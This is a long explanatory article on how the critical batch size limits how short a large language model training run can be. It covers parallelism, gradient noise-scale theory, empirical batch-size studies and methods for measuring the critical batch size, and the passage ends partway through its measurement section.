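# Critical batch size and how short an AI training run can be

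## What sets the length of a training run

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the program multiplies and adds with the incoming text. The largest models have trillions of them. To find good values for the weights, the developer trains the model by starting with random numbers, running text through the model, measuring the error in its predictions, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this with new text, up to millions of times. Training the largest models has recently taken about three months, on clusters that now exceed a hundred thousand chips. More chips can shorten a run, but only up to a point, because each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one.

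Models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. This quantity is zero for a perfect prediction and large for a confident mistake. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Chips compute the gradient in two passes, one forward through the model's layers to get the predictions and the loss, and one backward to find how each weight affected the loss. The optimizer is the rule for updating the weights using the gradient. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Common optimizers also keep running averages of earlier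 gradients.

Each such update of the weights is called a step. Developers compute the gradient for each step from a batch, a sample of the training text that usually contains millions of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, both had a batch size of 4 million tokens, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

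Steps form a chain. Write *w*₀ for the starting weights, *B*₁ and *B*₂ for the first two batches, *g* for the gradient and η for the small multiplier. With the simplest optimizer the first two steps are:

*w*₁ = *w*₀ − η · *g*(*w*₀, *B*₁)

*w*₂ = *w*₁ − η · *g*(*w*₁, *B*₂)

The second line needs the gradient at *w*₁, and *w*₁ does not exist until the first step ends. Idle chips could compute *g*(*w*₀, *B*₂) in the meantime, but that is a gradient at the old weights. Adding it to the first gradient is the same as taking a single step with a batch twice as large, which may be worth doing but is not equivalent to two steps.

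So the calendar time from the start of a run to its end, its wall-clock time, obeys a simple identity:

**wall-clock time = number of steps × time per step ÷ share of productive time**

The last term is the share of the run's time taken up by steps the developer keeps, as opposed to failures, restarts and repeated work. If those steps take 14 days and make up 90 percent of the run's time, the run lasts about 15.6 days.

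Adding chips can shorten each step directly. Doubling the chips halves the arithmetic each one does, but not the time they spend exchanging results. Adding chips reduces the number of steps only if the batch also grows. In a run that passes over its data once, the number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size, so a developer with twice the chips can double the batch and halve the number of steps while keeping the time per step the same. This works up to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save clearly fewer steps and waste data. Productive time tends to fall as chips are added, because more parts can break. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI staff member who said the next tenfold jump in scale after that model would need fault tolerance.

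### Dividing one step among many chips

Developers can split a training step across a cluster in four main ways, which differ mostly in how often the chips must exchange data.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups work independently through the forward and backward passes, then pool their gradients once, just before updating the weights. The batch size limits the number of copies, because each copy needs some text to process.

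Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several chips, which carry out one matrix multiplication together. The chips have to combine results after every one or two multiplications, more often than under any other method, so developers use it only between chips with very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink.

In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one group would work at a time. Developers reduce this idle time, called the pipeline bubble, by splitting the batch into micro-batches and feeding them in one after another.

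Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many sub-networks ("experts"), and a small routing mechanism sends each token to a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

Large runs combine these methods because the degrees of parallelism multiply, while the communication overheads roughly add. Epoch AI reports that Falcon-180B used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, which makes 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI training). Data parallelism splits the batch between copies of the model, and pipeline parallelism splits it into micro-batches. A larger batch therefore lets more chips do useful work within each step, as well as reducing the number of steps.

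### A running example

The later estimates assume a hypothetical training run of 5e26 FLOP (5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations). The model is dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter, and compute-optimal, meaning that its size and amount of data give the lowest loss for that much computation.

Two rules of thumb fix the rest. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, roughly two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass; Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, use the same formula. And a compute-optimal model gets about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Epoch takes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. With *N* parameters and *D* = 20*N* tokens:

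5e26 = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

*N* = √(5e26 ÷ 120) ≈ 2.04e12, or about 2 trillion parameters

*D* = 20*N* ≈ 4.1e13, or about 41 trillion tokens

One million chips, each doing 4e14 useful FLOP per second, together do 4e20 FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 5e26 FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. On 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 145 days.

The assumed speed of 4e14 FLOP per second per GPU is realistic, if a little dated. Epoch estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8e25 FLOP on around 16,000 GPUs, and gives the duration as around two months in one place and 89 days in another. Those figures imply an average of 3e14 to 4.6e14 FLOP per second per GPU, including time lost to stoppages. Newer hardware is faster. NVIDIA claims a record of 1,648 teraFLOP per second per GPU, about 1.6e15, for training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 machines. This is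 the vendor's own best result, and DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. NVIDIA also says that frontier developers have converged on such models, so a dense 2-trillion-parameter model serves more to simplify the arithmetic than to predict what any company is building.

The figure of 14.5 days assumes that a million chips can all stay busy, which depends on the batch size. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run has about 10 million steps, so each step can take only 0.12 seconds if the run is to finish in 14.5 days. Each chip's share of the batch would be four tokens, and no developer would set up a run that way. Unless the batch is much larger, most of the chips will spend their time waiting for each other.

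### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI keeps a list of training times for notable models. These are the figures for some of the largest language models in it:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 15 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3e23 | 38 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 95 |
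| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8e24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 90 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 3, training compute grew about 1,100-fold, while the length of the run grew sixfold. The remaining factor of nearly 190 came from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. Falcon-180B, the longest language-model run on the list at 180 days, used a comparatively small cluster. Grok 3 is close to the running example. It used 3.5e26 FLOP in 90 days, an average of 4.5e19 FLOP per second, which is about what 112,000 of the example's chips would deliver.

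In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 per year. A single growth rate doesn't fit the table above well, because almost all of the lengthening came before GPT-4. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, compute increased 17-fold while the training run stayed at about three months. Developers used their additional chips for larger runs of the same length, although they could have made the runs shorter instead.

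Less information is available on newer runs. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on that many, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports. The only figure for the run's length, 90 to 120 days, comes from Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which names no source for it. The same article puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, almost exactly what 100,000 GPUs would cost over 90 to 120 days at its hourly price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU. So somebody may well have assumed the duration in order to estimate the cost. A run of that length would fit the pattern, but the figure is weak evidence for it.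 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects 400,000 GPUs to be used for what follows. At the example's speed, the 5e26 run would take 36 days on that many chips.

In June 2026 Elon Musk said that xAI would release new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). A company with several clusters can train several models at once, so monthly releases don't require each run to finish within a month. xAI's 1.5-trillion-parameter model finished training in late May. In mid-July, according to the Russian-language article *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026), Musk expected a 2-trillion-parameter successor to finish its initial training the following week. The two finish dates would be about two months apart, but they don't show when either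 run began.

### Why developers stop within about six months

According to Epoch AI, training runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and software used for a longer run risk becoming obsolete before it ends. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) built a simple model of this in *The longest training run*. A developer with a fixed budget and deadline must choose when to buy chips and start training. Starting earlier leaves more time to compute, but waiting gets better chips for the same money. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a rate *g* per year, a run of length *L* that ends on the deadline performs computation proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest at *L* = 1/*g*.

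The optimal length then depends on which growth rates *g* includes. Hardware improvement alone, at 0.28 a year, gives 3.6 years. Adding better training algorithms, at 0.54, lowers the optimum to 1.2 years, and adding budget growth, at 1.03, lowers it to six and a half months. Epoch AI later revised the inputs to a 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware. It left out budget growth, reasoning that developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. With these inputs, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, which gives an optimum of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year, the same formula would give about 4.6 months.

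Developers do not seem to reason this way. A LessWrong post, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, tested the model from *The longest training run* on 95 past runs. The average run used a type of GPU that was two and a half years old, so its developers had not been timing their start to catch the newest hardware. New chips also arrive a year or two apart, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware, and the chips keep their value after the run. All but the tightest of the model's upper bounds passed the test, but many other models would have passed too. In a comment on the post, a researcher at Epoch agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late, but still expected a ceiling of around a year to hold. That trade-off seems to be the better explanation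 for three-month runs, which are well below even the revised optimum. If it is right, a company that saw a large advantage in finishing sooner would have good reason to use its chips to shorten the run.

AI research done by AI systems could create such an advantage. A system that helps with research can write code or run a small experiment within hours or days, but a better architecture or a better way of pretraining (the long first phase, on general text) improves the frontier model only when somebody trains a new one from scratch. Other gains come sooner. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi interprets OpenAI's published loss figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, the further training of an existing model, and from the shift to reasoning models. He also thinks they show pretraining improving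 again since GPT-5.3, though he notes that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects this is a measurement artifact. Apart from building chips and data centres, training a new model from scratch is the slowest part of AI improving AI. A developer that trains one model after another gets two or three generations a year if each run takes 145 days, and would get 25 if each took 14.5 days.

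## How batch size trades extra data for fewer steps

To keep a million chips busy, the developer in the running example needs batches much larger than 4 million tokens. Larger batches reduce the number of steps but increase the data needed to reach the same loss. The standard account of this trade-off is *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018). It starts from the fact that a batch gives only an estimate of the gradient, and that larger batches give better estimates.

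### Progress in a single step

The true gradient, *G*, is the gradient of the average loss over all the text the developer could draw on. Computing it would mean processing all of that text for every step, so developers instead use *g*, the average gradient over a batch. If a batch holds *B* examples drawn at random, *g* equals *G* on average, and its variance is the variance of a single example's gradient divided by *B*. As in an opinion poll, quadrupling the sample size halves the error. Because the gradient has one entry per weight, the single-example variance is a matrix, Σ, with the variance for each weight on its diagonal.

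A step subtracts η*g* from the weights *w*, where η is the small multiplier from the previous section, usually called the learning rate. For small moves, the new loss is approximately

*L*(*w* − η*g*) ≈ *L*(*w*) − η *G*ᵀ*g* + ½ η² *g*ᵀ*Hg*

The second term on the right is the slope times the distance moved. The third contains the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of the loss. Curvature can make a step too long, because the slope flattens along the way and may turn upward.

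The next move is to average over all the batches that chance could have produced. The average of *g* is *G*. The average of *g*ᵀ*Hg* is *G*ᵀ*HG* plus a contribution from the noise, tr(*H*Σ)/*B*, where tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. So

average new loss = *L*(*w*) − η|*G*|² + ½ η² (*G*ᵀ*HG* + tr(*H*Σ)/*B*)

The noise appears only in the last term. It doesn't slow the average movement downhill, since the errors cancel, but it scatters the weights up the sides of the valley, and the cost of that scatter grows with the square of the learning rate. A noisier gradient therefore calls for a lower learning rate. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best one:

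best η = ηmax ÷ (1 + *B*noise/*B*), with ηmax = |*G*|² ÷ *G*ᵀ*HG*

*B*noise = tr(*H*Σ) ÷ *G*ᵀ*HG*

Here ηmax is the best learning rate for a gradient without noise, and *B*noise is the full gradient noise scale. With the best η put back into the formula for the loss, the result is

**progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + *B*noise/*B*)**

where the maximum is ½|*G*|⁴ ÷ *G*ᵀ*HG*, the fall in loss from a perfect gradient. When *B* is far below the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. When *B* equals the noise scale, a step makes half the maximum progress. Far above it, a larger batch adds almost nothing, because any two random batches already give nearly the same gradient.

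Computing the Hessian of a large model costs too much, so McCandlish and his co-authors mostly used a simplified noise scale. If the loss curves equally in every direction, *H* is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out:

*B*simple = tr(Σ) ÷ |*G*|²

The noise scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If a model has only one weight, the true slope is 1, and the slopes from single examples scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 10, the noise scale is 10² ÷ 1² = 100 examples. A batch of 25 has a standard error of 2, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, about 31 percent of such batches push the weight in the wrong direction. The average step at this batch size makes 20 percent of the maximum progress. That share rises to 50 percent with 100 examples, 80 percent with 400, and 99 percent with 10,000.

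Measuring the simplified noise scale takes almost no extra computation in a run that already uses data parallelism. The average squared length of a batch gradient is |*G*|² + tr(Σ)/*B*, so noise makes gradients from small batches longer. The squared lengths before and after the groups of chips pool their gradients give two equations for the two unknowns, |*G*|² and tr(Σ). Each measurement is noisy, so developers have to average over many steps.

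### From one step to a whole run

With a batch of size *B*, it takes 1 + *B*noise/*B* steps to make as much progress as one step with a perfect gradient. Those steps use *B* + *B*noise examples in total. If a run would need *S*min steps to reach a certain loss with perfect gradients, and the noise scale *B*noise stayed constant, the run would take *S* = *S*min(1 + *B*noise/*B*) steps and *E* = *S*min(*B* + *B*noise) examples. As the batch shrinks, *E* falls towards *E*min = *S*min × *B*noise, the minimum number of examples needed to reach that loss.

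In practice the noise scale changes during training. For a fixed batch size the sums keep the same form, with the noise scale's average over the run in place of the constant. That average is the theory's prediction for the critical batch size, *B*crit, which McCandlish's team defined as *E*min/*S*min. The two totals become

*S* = *S*min (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

*E* = *E*min (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

and multiplying the two excesses together eliminates the batch size:

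**(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1**

All of these quantities are defined for a particular target loss. Reaching a lower loss takes more steps and more data, and the critical batch size is usually larger too.

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Steps ÷ minimum | Data ÷ minimum | Reduction in steps from doubling the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.83-fold |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.71-fold |
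| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.50-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.33-fold |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.20-fold |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.11-fold |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.05-fold |

The tradeoff between steps and data changes gradually as batch size grows, even around the critical batch size, *B*crit, where a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. A developer who will accept only 20 percent more data than the minimum can use a batch size of at most a fifth of *B*crit. The formulas also imply that, at a batch size of *x* times *B*crit, reducing the steps by 1 percent requires about *x* percent more data. That is about 0.1 percent more data at a tenth of the critical batch size and 4 percent more at four times the critical size.

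The running example uses 100,000 chips and takes 145 days to train on 41 trillion tokens. If its batch is 0.2 times the critical size, raising it to 4 times the critical size cuts the number of steps from 6 to 1.25 times the minimum, a 4.8-fold reduction. The data rises from 1.2 to 5 times the minimum, or about 4.2-fold. Keeping the time per step the same takes 20 times as many chips, so the run now lasts 30 days on 2 million chips and uses 171 trillion tokens. It also uses 4.2 times as much computing, because it runs 20 times as many chips for 1/4.8 of the time.

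Increasing the batch only to the critical size would be a much better tradeoff, requiring 500,000 chips, 48 days and 68 trillion tokens. No batch size could bring this run below about 24 days, because its number of steps can fall at most sixfold. Shortening the run further would require faster steps.

### How well the noise scale predicts the limit

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained models on tasks ranging from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. They trained on each task at many batch sizes, searched for the best learning rate for each, and recorded how many steps and examples it took to reach several levels of performance. They then fitted the curve to these points to estimate the critical batch size. They measured the simplified noise scale separately, from a single run per task.

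| Task | Batch counted in | Critical batch size, early in run | Critical batch size, average | Simplified noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing and reconstructing house-number images | images | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Classifying handwritten digits | images | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| Classifying house numbers | images | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | images | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
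| Predicting text | tokens | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one player a side | frames | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five players a side | frames | not measured | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

The paper reports critical batch sizes from 20 examples to over 10 million, and concludes that the noise scale predicts them to within an order of magnitude. The top of that range is less certain because full tests on five-a-side Dota would have cost too much, so the researchers used the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using as a lower bound. Across the tasks they measured, the average critical batch size varied 75,000-fold, from 40 to 3 million, and the noise scale broadly followed it.

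Individual predictions were less accurate. The noise scale was 20 times too low for the image-reconstruction task, 10 times too low for one-a-side Dota and 8 times too high for house-number classification. The researchers could not explain why it was too low for some tasks and too high for others. A tenfold error is serious when estimating how short a run can be, because *S*min is *E*min/*B*crit and is wrong by the same factor. The trade-off curve was more accurate than the noise scale, and in most tasks it closely fitted the measured steps and data, whatever the value of *B*crit.

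Both quantities typically grew at least tenfold during a run. As the loss approaches its minimum, the true gradient shrinks while the variation between examples stays roughly the same, so the ratio rises. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a blog post on the same research, explains the growth more intuitively. An image classifier first learns edges and textures, which appear in almost any handful of images. It later learns whole objects, and a much larger batch still contains new information about those. Some of the growth reflects the learning rate instead. When the researchers divided the learning rate by 16 in the middle of a run, the noise scale rose 16-fold, and it returned to roughly its old value when they restored the learning rate. A noise scale measured with a badly chosen learning rate is therefore of little use.

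According to the theory, the best schedule raises the batch size in proportion to the square root of the noise scale as the noise scale grows. For house-number classification, the predicted saving was only about 4 percent. The actual saving was modest but sometimes larger than predicted, and it included a drop in the minimum number of steps, which the researchers had not expected from the theory.

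Model size affected the noise scale only indirectly, through the loss. Three sizes of language model had about the same noise scale at the same loss, but the largest reached a lower loss and so ended with a higher noise scale. OpenAI inferred that more powerful models and harder tasks could be trained with larger batches, which would remove one possible obstacle to the growth of training runs. For language models this was a long extrapolation, because the evidence came from a single-layer LSTM, a type of network that transformers have since replaced, trained on sequences of 20 tokens.

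### An independent study at Google

Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google measured the effect of batch size by experiment, without a theory of noise. Their paper, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2019), first circulated in 2018, at about the same time as the OpenAI paper. They chose a target error on held-out data (examples the model never trains on) and counted how many steps each batch size needed to reach it. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of model, data set and training algorithm. The data sets ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences, and the models included transformers.

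The study was so large because the team tuned training separately for each batch size. They searched for the best learning rate, momentum (the weight given to earlier gradients) and, where they used one, schedule for lowering the learning rate. Most searches included 100 trials that did not diverge. If the best trial was near the edge of the search range, they repeated the search with a different range.

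All the workloads showed the same three regimes:

- **Perfect scaling:** doubling the batch halves the number of steps.
- **Diminishing returns:** doubling the batch still saves steps, but less than half of them.
- **No further benefit:** the number of steps stays the same however large the batch.

Perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 examples in some workloads and 8,192 in others. The largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536. Plotting the formula *S* = *S*min(1 + *B*crit/*B*) shows these regimes, although its perfect scaling is only approximate. Doubling the batch size from 1 to 2 percent of the critical batch size cuts steps 1.98-fold rather than 2-fold, and doubling it from 10 to 20 percent cuts them 1.83-fold.

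The two studies differ more on what determines the limit. OpenAI stresses how varied the data looks to the model. In the Google experiments, the data set usually mattered less than the model and the training algorithm. On the same corpus of news text, a transformer could use larger batches than an LSTM, and narrow transformers could use larger batches than wide ones. Adding momentum extended perfect scaling on one image task from a batch size of 16 to 256. The noise scale has no term for the optimizer, so this 16-fold change is hard to explain with the theory. Later optimizers have also moved the limit.

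A second group, Lee, Torr and colleagues, repeated the experiment on small image tasks in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020), with batches from 2 to 16,384. They found the same three regimes, including in networks from which they had removed up to 90 percent of the weights. They also derived the relation *S* ≈ *c*₁/*B* + *c*₂ from a general bound on how fast gradient methods converge. This matches the OpenAI formula, with *c*₂ as the minimum number of steps and *c*₁ as the minimum data. The argument is loose because *c*₂ depends on the best learning rate, which tended to rise with batch size in their experiments. Even so, two quite different derivations and two large sets of experiments agree on the shape of the curve.

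### Which assumptions fail for language models

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This changes which noise matters. The usual noise scale is based on the gradient's Euclidean length, and *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) proposes other measures for optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient entry or that rescale whole weight matrices. McCandlish's team had earlier tried rescaling gradients as Adam does, with mixed results.

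Plain gradient descent is a fair approximation when batches are small. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that on language models about the size of GPT-2, stochastic gradient descent with carefully tuned momentum and a cap on the length of the gradient competes with Adam at small batch sizes, but Adam is clearly better at large ones. The approximation is therefore weakest at the batch sizes a developer would use to shorten a run.

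The simplified noise scale also requires a well-conditioned loss surface, meaning one that curves about equally in all directions. A neural network's loss curves steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most others, and the noise also differs between directions. The full noise scale allows for uneven curvature, and it predicted the critical batch size better in the one task where the OpenAI researchers measured both scales. They reported that the two typically differ only by a small constant factor. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that nobody knows what the factor is for a given language model, or whether a constant one exists. When they measured the critical batch size directly on two language models, it was several orders of magnitude larger than the noise scale.

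The formula for progress assumes the best learning rate at every batch size, and that rate changes with the batch size. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), it rises in proportion to the batch size under plain gradient descent, as long as the batch size is far below the noise scale. Under Adam, it rises with the square root of the batch size and starts to fall once the batch size exceeds the noise scale. Shallue and colleagues found that neither rule held across all their workloads. If a developer doesn't retune the learning rate, larger batches will stop helping sooner than they otherwise would.

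The theory also covers only how far the next step can lower the loss. In practice, the average update tended to settle at about twice the length that would lower the loss most. In the quadratic approximation, a step that long gains nothing, so the formula can't literally describe progress. The OpenAI researchers attributed this to weights bouncing back and forth across the steep directions while drifting slowly along the flat ones. They argued that the formula can still give the relative speed of different batch sizes, and their fits support this.

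For language models, then, the failures mostly affect estimates of the critical batch size from the noise scale. The curve doesn't depend on plain gradient descent, or even on curvature, if *B*crit is measured from training runs at several batch sizes. Those runs take far more compute than measuring the noise scale, but they are a safer basis for an estimate.

### Do large batches produce worse models?

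Fewer steps would be of little use if the resulting model did worse on new data, and in the late 2010s many researchers thought large batches had this effect. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that large batches led to "sharp" minima, where the loss rises quickly in the surrounding area, and that these solutions made more errors on examples outside the training set. An older idea was that noise from small batches might help by shaking the weights out of poor solutions. But Hoffer and colleagues argued that large batches did as well if training went on long enough, and Goyal and colleagues raised the batch size for an ImageNet classifier from 64 to 8,192 with no loss of accuracy.

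Shallue and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that differences in tuning and budgets could explain much of the disagreement. Keskar's group had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes they compared. Several other groups had tuned the learning rate for one batch size, often the smallest, and used a rule of thumb for the rest, which favours the tuned batch size.

Other studies gave every batch size the same number of passes over the data. Doubling the batch size then halves the number of updates, so the larger batch can match the smaller one's result only where scaling is perfect. Masters and Luschi, for example, found that an image classifier got worse at batch sizes above 16. The Google team confirmed that perfect scaling ended at 16 with the plain gradient descent used in that study. Momentum extended perfect scaling to 256 on the same task. Fixing the number of steps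 instead favors larger batches, because they see more data.

With separate tuning and no such handicap, the team never saw a larger batch need more steps to reach the target error on held-out data. On ImageNet, however, batches above 16,384 reached the target within the training budget only when the team added label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions and so reduces overfitting. Noise from small batches seems to protect a model against memorising its training data, but other methods can do the same.

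The problem is even smaller for a language model that sees its data only once. Each batch is new text, so the model has little opportunity to memorise, and the loss on the next batch already measures performance on unseen text. In this setting, a large batch requires more data but doesn't make the model worse.

### Is the smallest batch really the most efficient?

The formula *E* = *E*min(1 + *B*/*B*crit) implies that a smaller batch always reduces the data a run needs, so the most data-efficient batch is a single example. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, regards this as a central flaw. Researchers who train language models with AdamW, the most common version of Adam, find that the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens is much larger than one and grows with the number of tokens. Schaipp proposes a different formula, in which the loss has separate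 penalties for a small batch and for few steps, so the best batch size lies between the extremes.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues had already argued in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) that the apparent optimum comes from incomplete tuning. In Adam's running average of squared gradients, the decay rate β₂ sets how quickly old gradients lose influence. Most developers leave β₂ unchanged when they change the batch size. But old gradients lose a fixed fraction of their weight at each step, so with smaller batches the average covers fewer tokens and becomes erratic. Keeping the average's half-life constant in tokens fixes this. For example, a β₂ of 0.95 at 512 sequences per batch corresponds to 0.9999 at one sequence per batch.

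With this change, the team trained language models stably at a batch size of one sequence, and small batches matched or beat larger ones for the same computation. When they repeated an earlier experiment in which both very small and very large batches had done badly, slowing the decay removed the penalty for small batches. The formula's prediction thus holds under careful tuning, at least for small models. The exhaustive searches used a model with 30 million parameters, and the largest pretraining run used one with 1.3 billion, over a thousand times fewer than the running example.

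Schaipp's data do not settle the dispute. He took the best result across learning rates for each combination of model size, batch size and number of steps, so the explanation from Marek and colleagues remains possible. Whoever is right, a developer with ordinary AdamW settings should not expect to save data by going below the usual batch sizes, and the table above probably overstates how much extra data is needed to go from a very small batch to a moderate one. The dispute has less bearing on the shortest possible run, which depends on how training behaves at large batch sizes. Schaipp considers both his formula and the older one able to describe how steps fall as the batch grows in that range, and both imply a minimum number of steps, however large the batch.

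## Measuring the critical batch size and extrapolating it to larger runs

To use the trade-off curve for a planned run, a developer needs to estimate the critical batch size. One method takes almost no compute but can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. More dependable methods need many training runs, which would take too much compute at the scale of the running example, so researchers do them on small models and extrapolate.

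### Reading the noise scale off a run

The method that needs the least compute comes from the 2018 theory and involves measuring the gradient noise scale and taking it as the critical batch size. OpenAI used it when training GPT-3, according to Merrill and colleagues. The noise scale can also be measured after training with little compute. Merrill's team did this with saved copies of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, open language models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. They compared the squared lengths of gradients from batches of 1 and 64, averaging over 4,096 batches to reduce the noise, and needed only one GPU per saved copy.

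These noise scales were orders of magnitude too low, and for the 7B model they also followed a different trend over the run from the critical batch size that the team measured directly. Part of the difficulty is statistical. Calculating the noise scale requires dividing by the squared length of the true gradient, and some individual estimates of that squared length were negative, which is impossible for the true value.

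An error of this size would mislead anyone planning a short run. If the true limit is 17 million tokens, the running example needs 2.4 million steps, or 28 days at one second per step. Someone relying on a noise scale a hundred times too low would calculate 240 million steps, or nearly eight years.

### Branching from a checkpoint

Merrill's direct method starts several short runs from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages saved partway through training. Each run uses a batch *k* times the original size and a learning rate √*k* times the original, a common rule for Adam. After 2 billion tokens, the team compares the smoothed losses. The critical batch size is the largest batch size whose loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

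The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. OLMo 1B reached half that level after 168 billion tokens and the full level after 503 billion. OLMo 7B followed a similar curve up to its last checkpoint, at about 2 trillion tokens.

The systematic measurements on OLMo 7B took 100 branches, or 200 billion tokens, about a tenth of the training up to that last checkpoint. A single measurement, with eight branches from one checkpoint of the running example, would use only 16 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of the run. But it requires a checkpoint from the run itself, so a developer who wants to choose the batch size before launch must measure on a smaller model and assume that the result applies to the larger one.

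The method's weak point is that it combines a short branch with a loose tolerance. Schaipp reproduces a loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs in 2024. Under this formula, training on 2 billion more tokens after the first 503 billion lowers the loss by less than 0.0002, about one-sixtieth of the tolerance. A branch that learned nothing from those 2 billion tokens would therefore pass. Late in training, the test mostly shows whether the loss has recovered from the change in batch size and learning rate. Large batches also get few steps in which to recover. At 8,192 documents per batch, the largest size the team tried, 2 billion tokens is only 60 steps. Merrill and his co-authors acknowledge that longer branches might give higher critical batch sizes.

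So the plateau of 17 million tokens is better evidence that batches of this size are safe than that larger ones are wasteful. A full training run also suggests they are safe, since a 1B model that used 4,096 documents per batch from the start ended only 0.002 above one that used 1,024.

### Sweeping batch sizes to a target loss

Zhang and colleagues used the most direct method. They trained models many times from scratch and counted the steps each batch size needed to reach the same loss. They used five transformers, from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and a public collection of web text. Each model's target was the loss it reached after training on about 20 tokens per parameter with a batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens. They then tried batches from 64 to 16,384 sequences.

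Developers usually lower the learning rate towards a planned end point, but in this experiment nobody knows in advance when a run will reach its target. So the team kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up and evaluated a running average of the weights. The averaging removes much of the noise that a falling learning rate would remove, and it worked about as well as the usual schedules.

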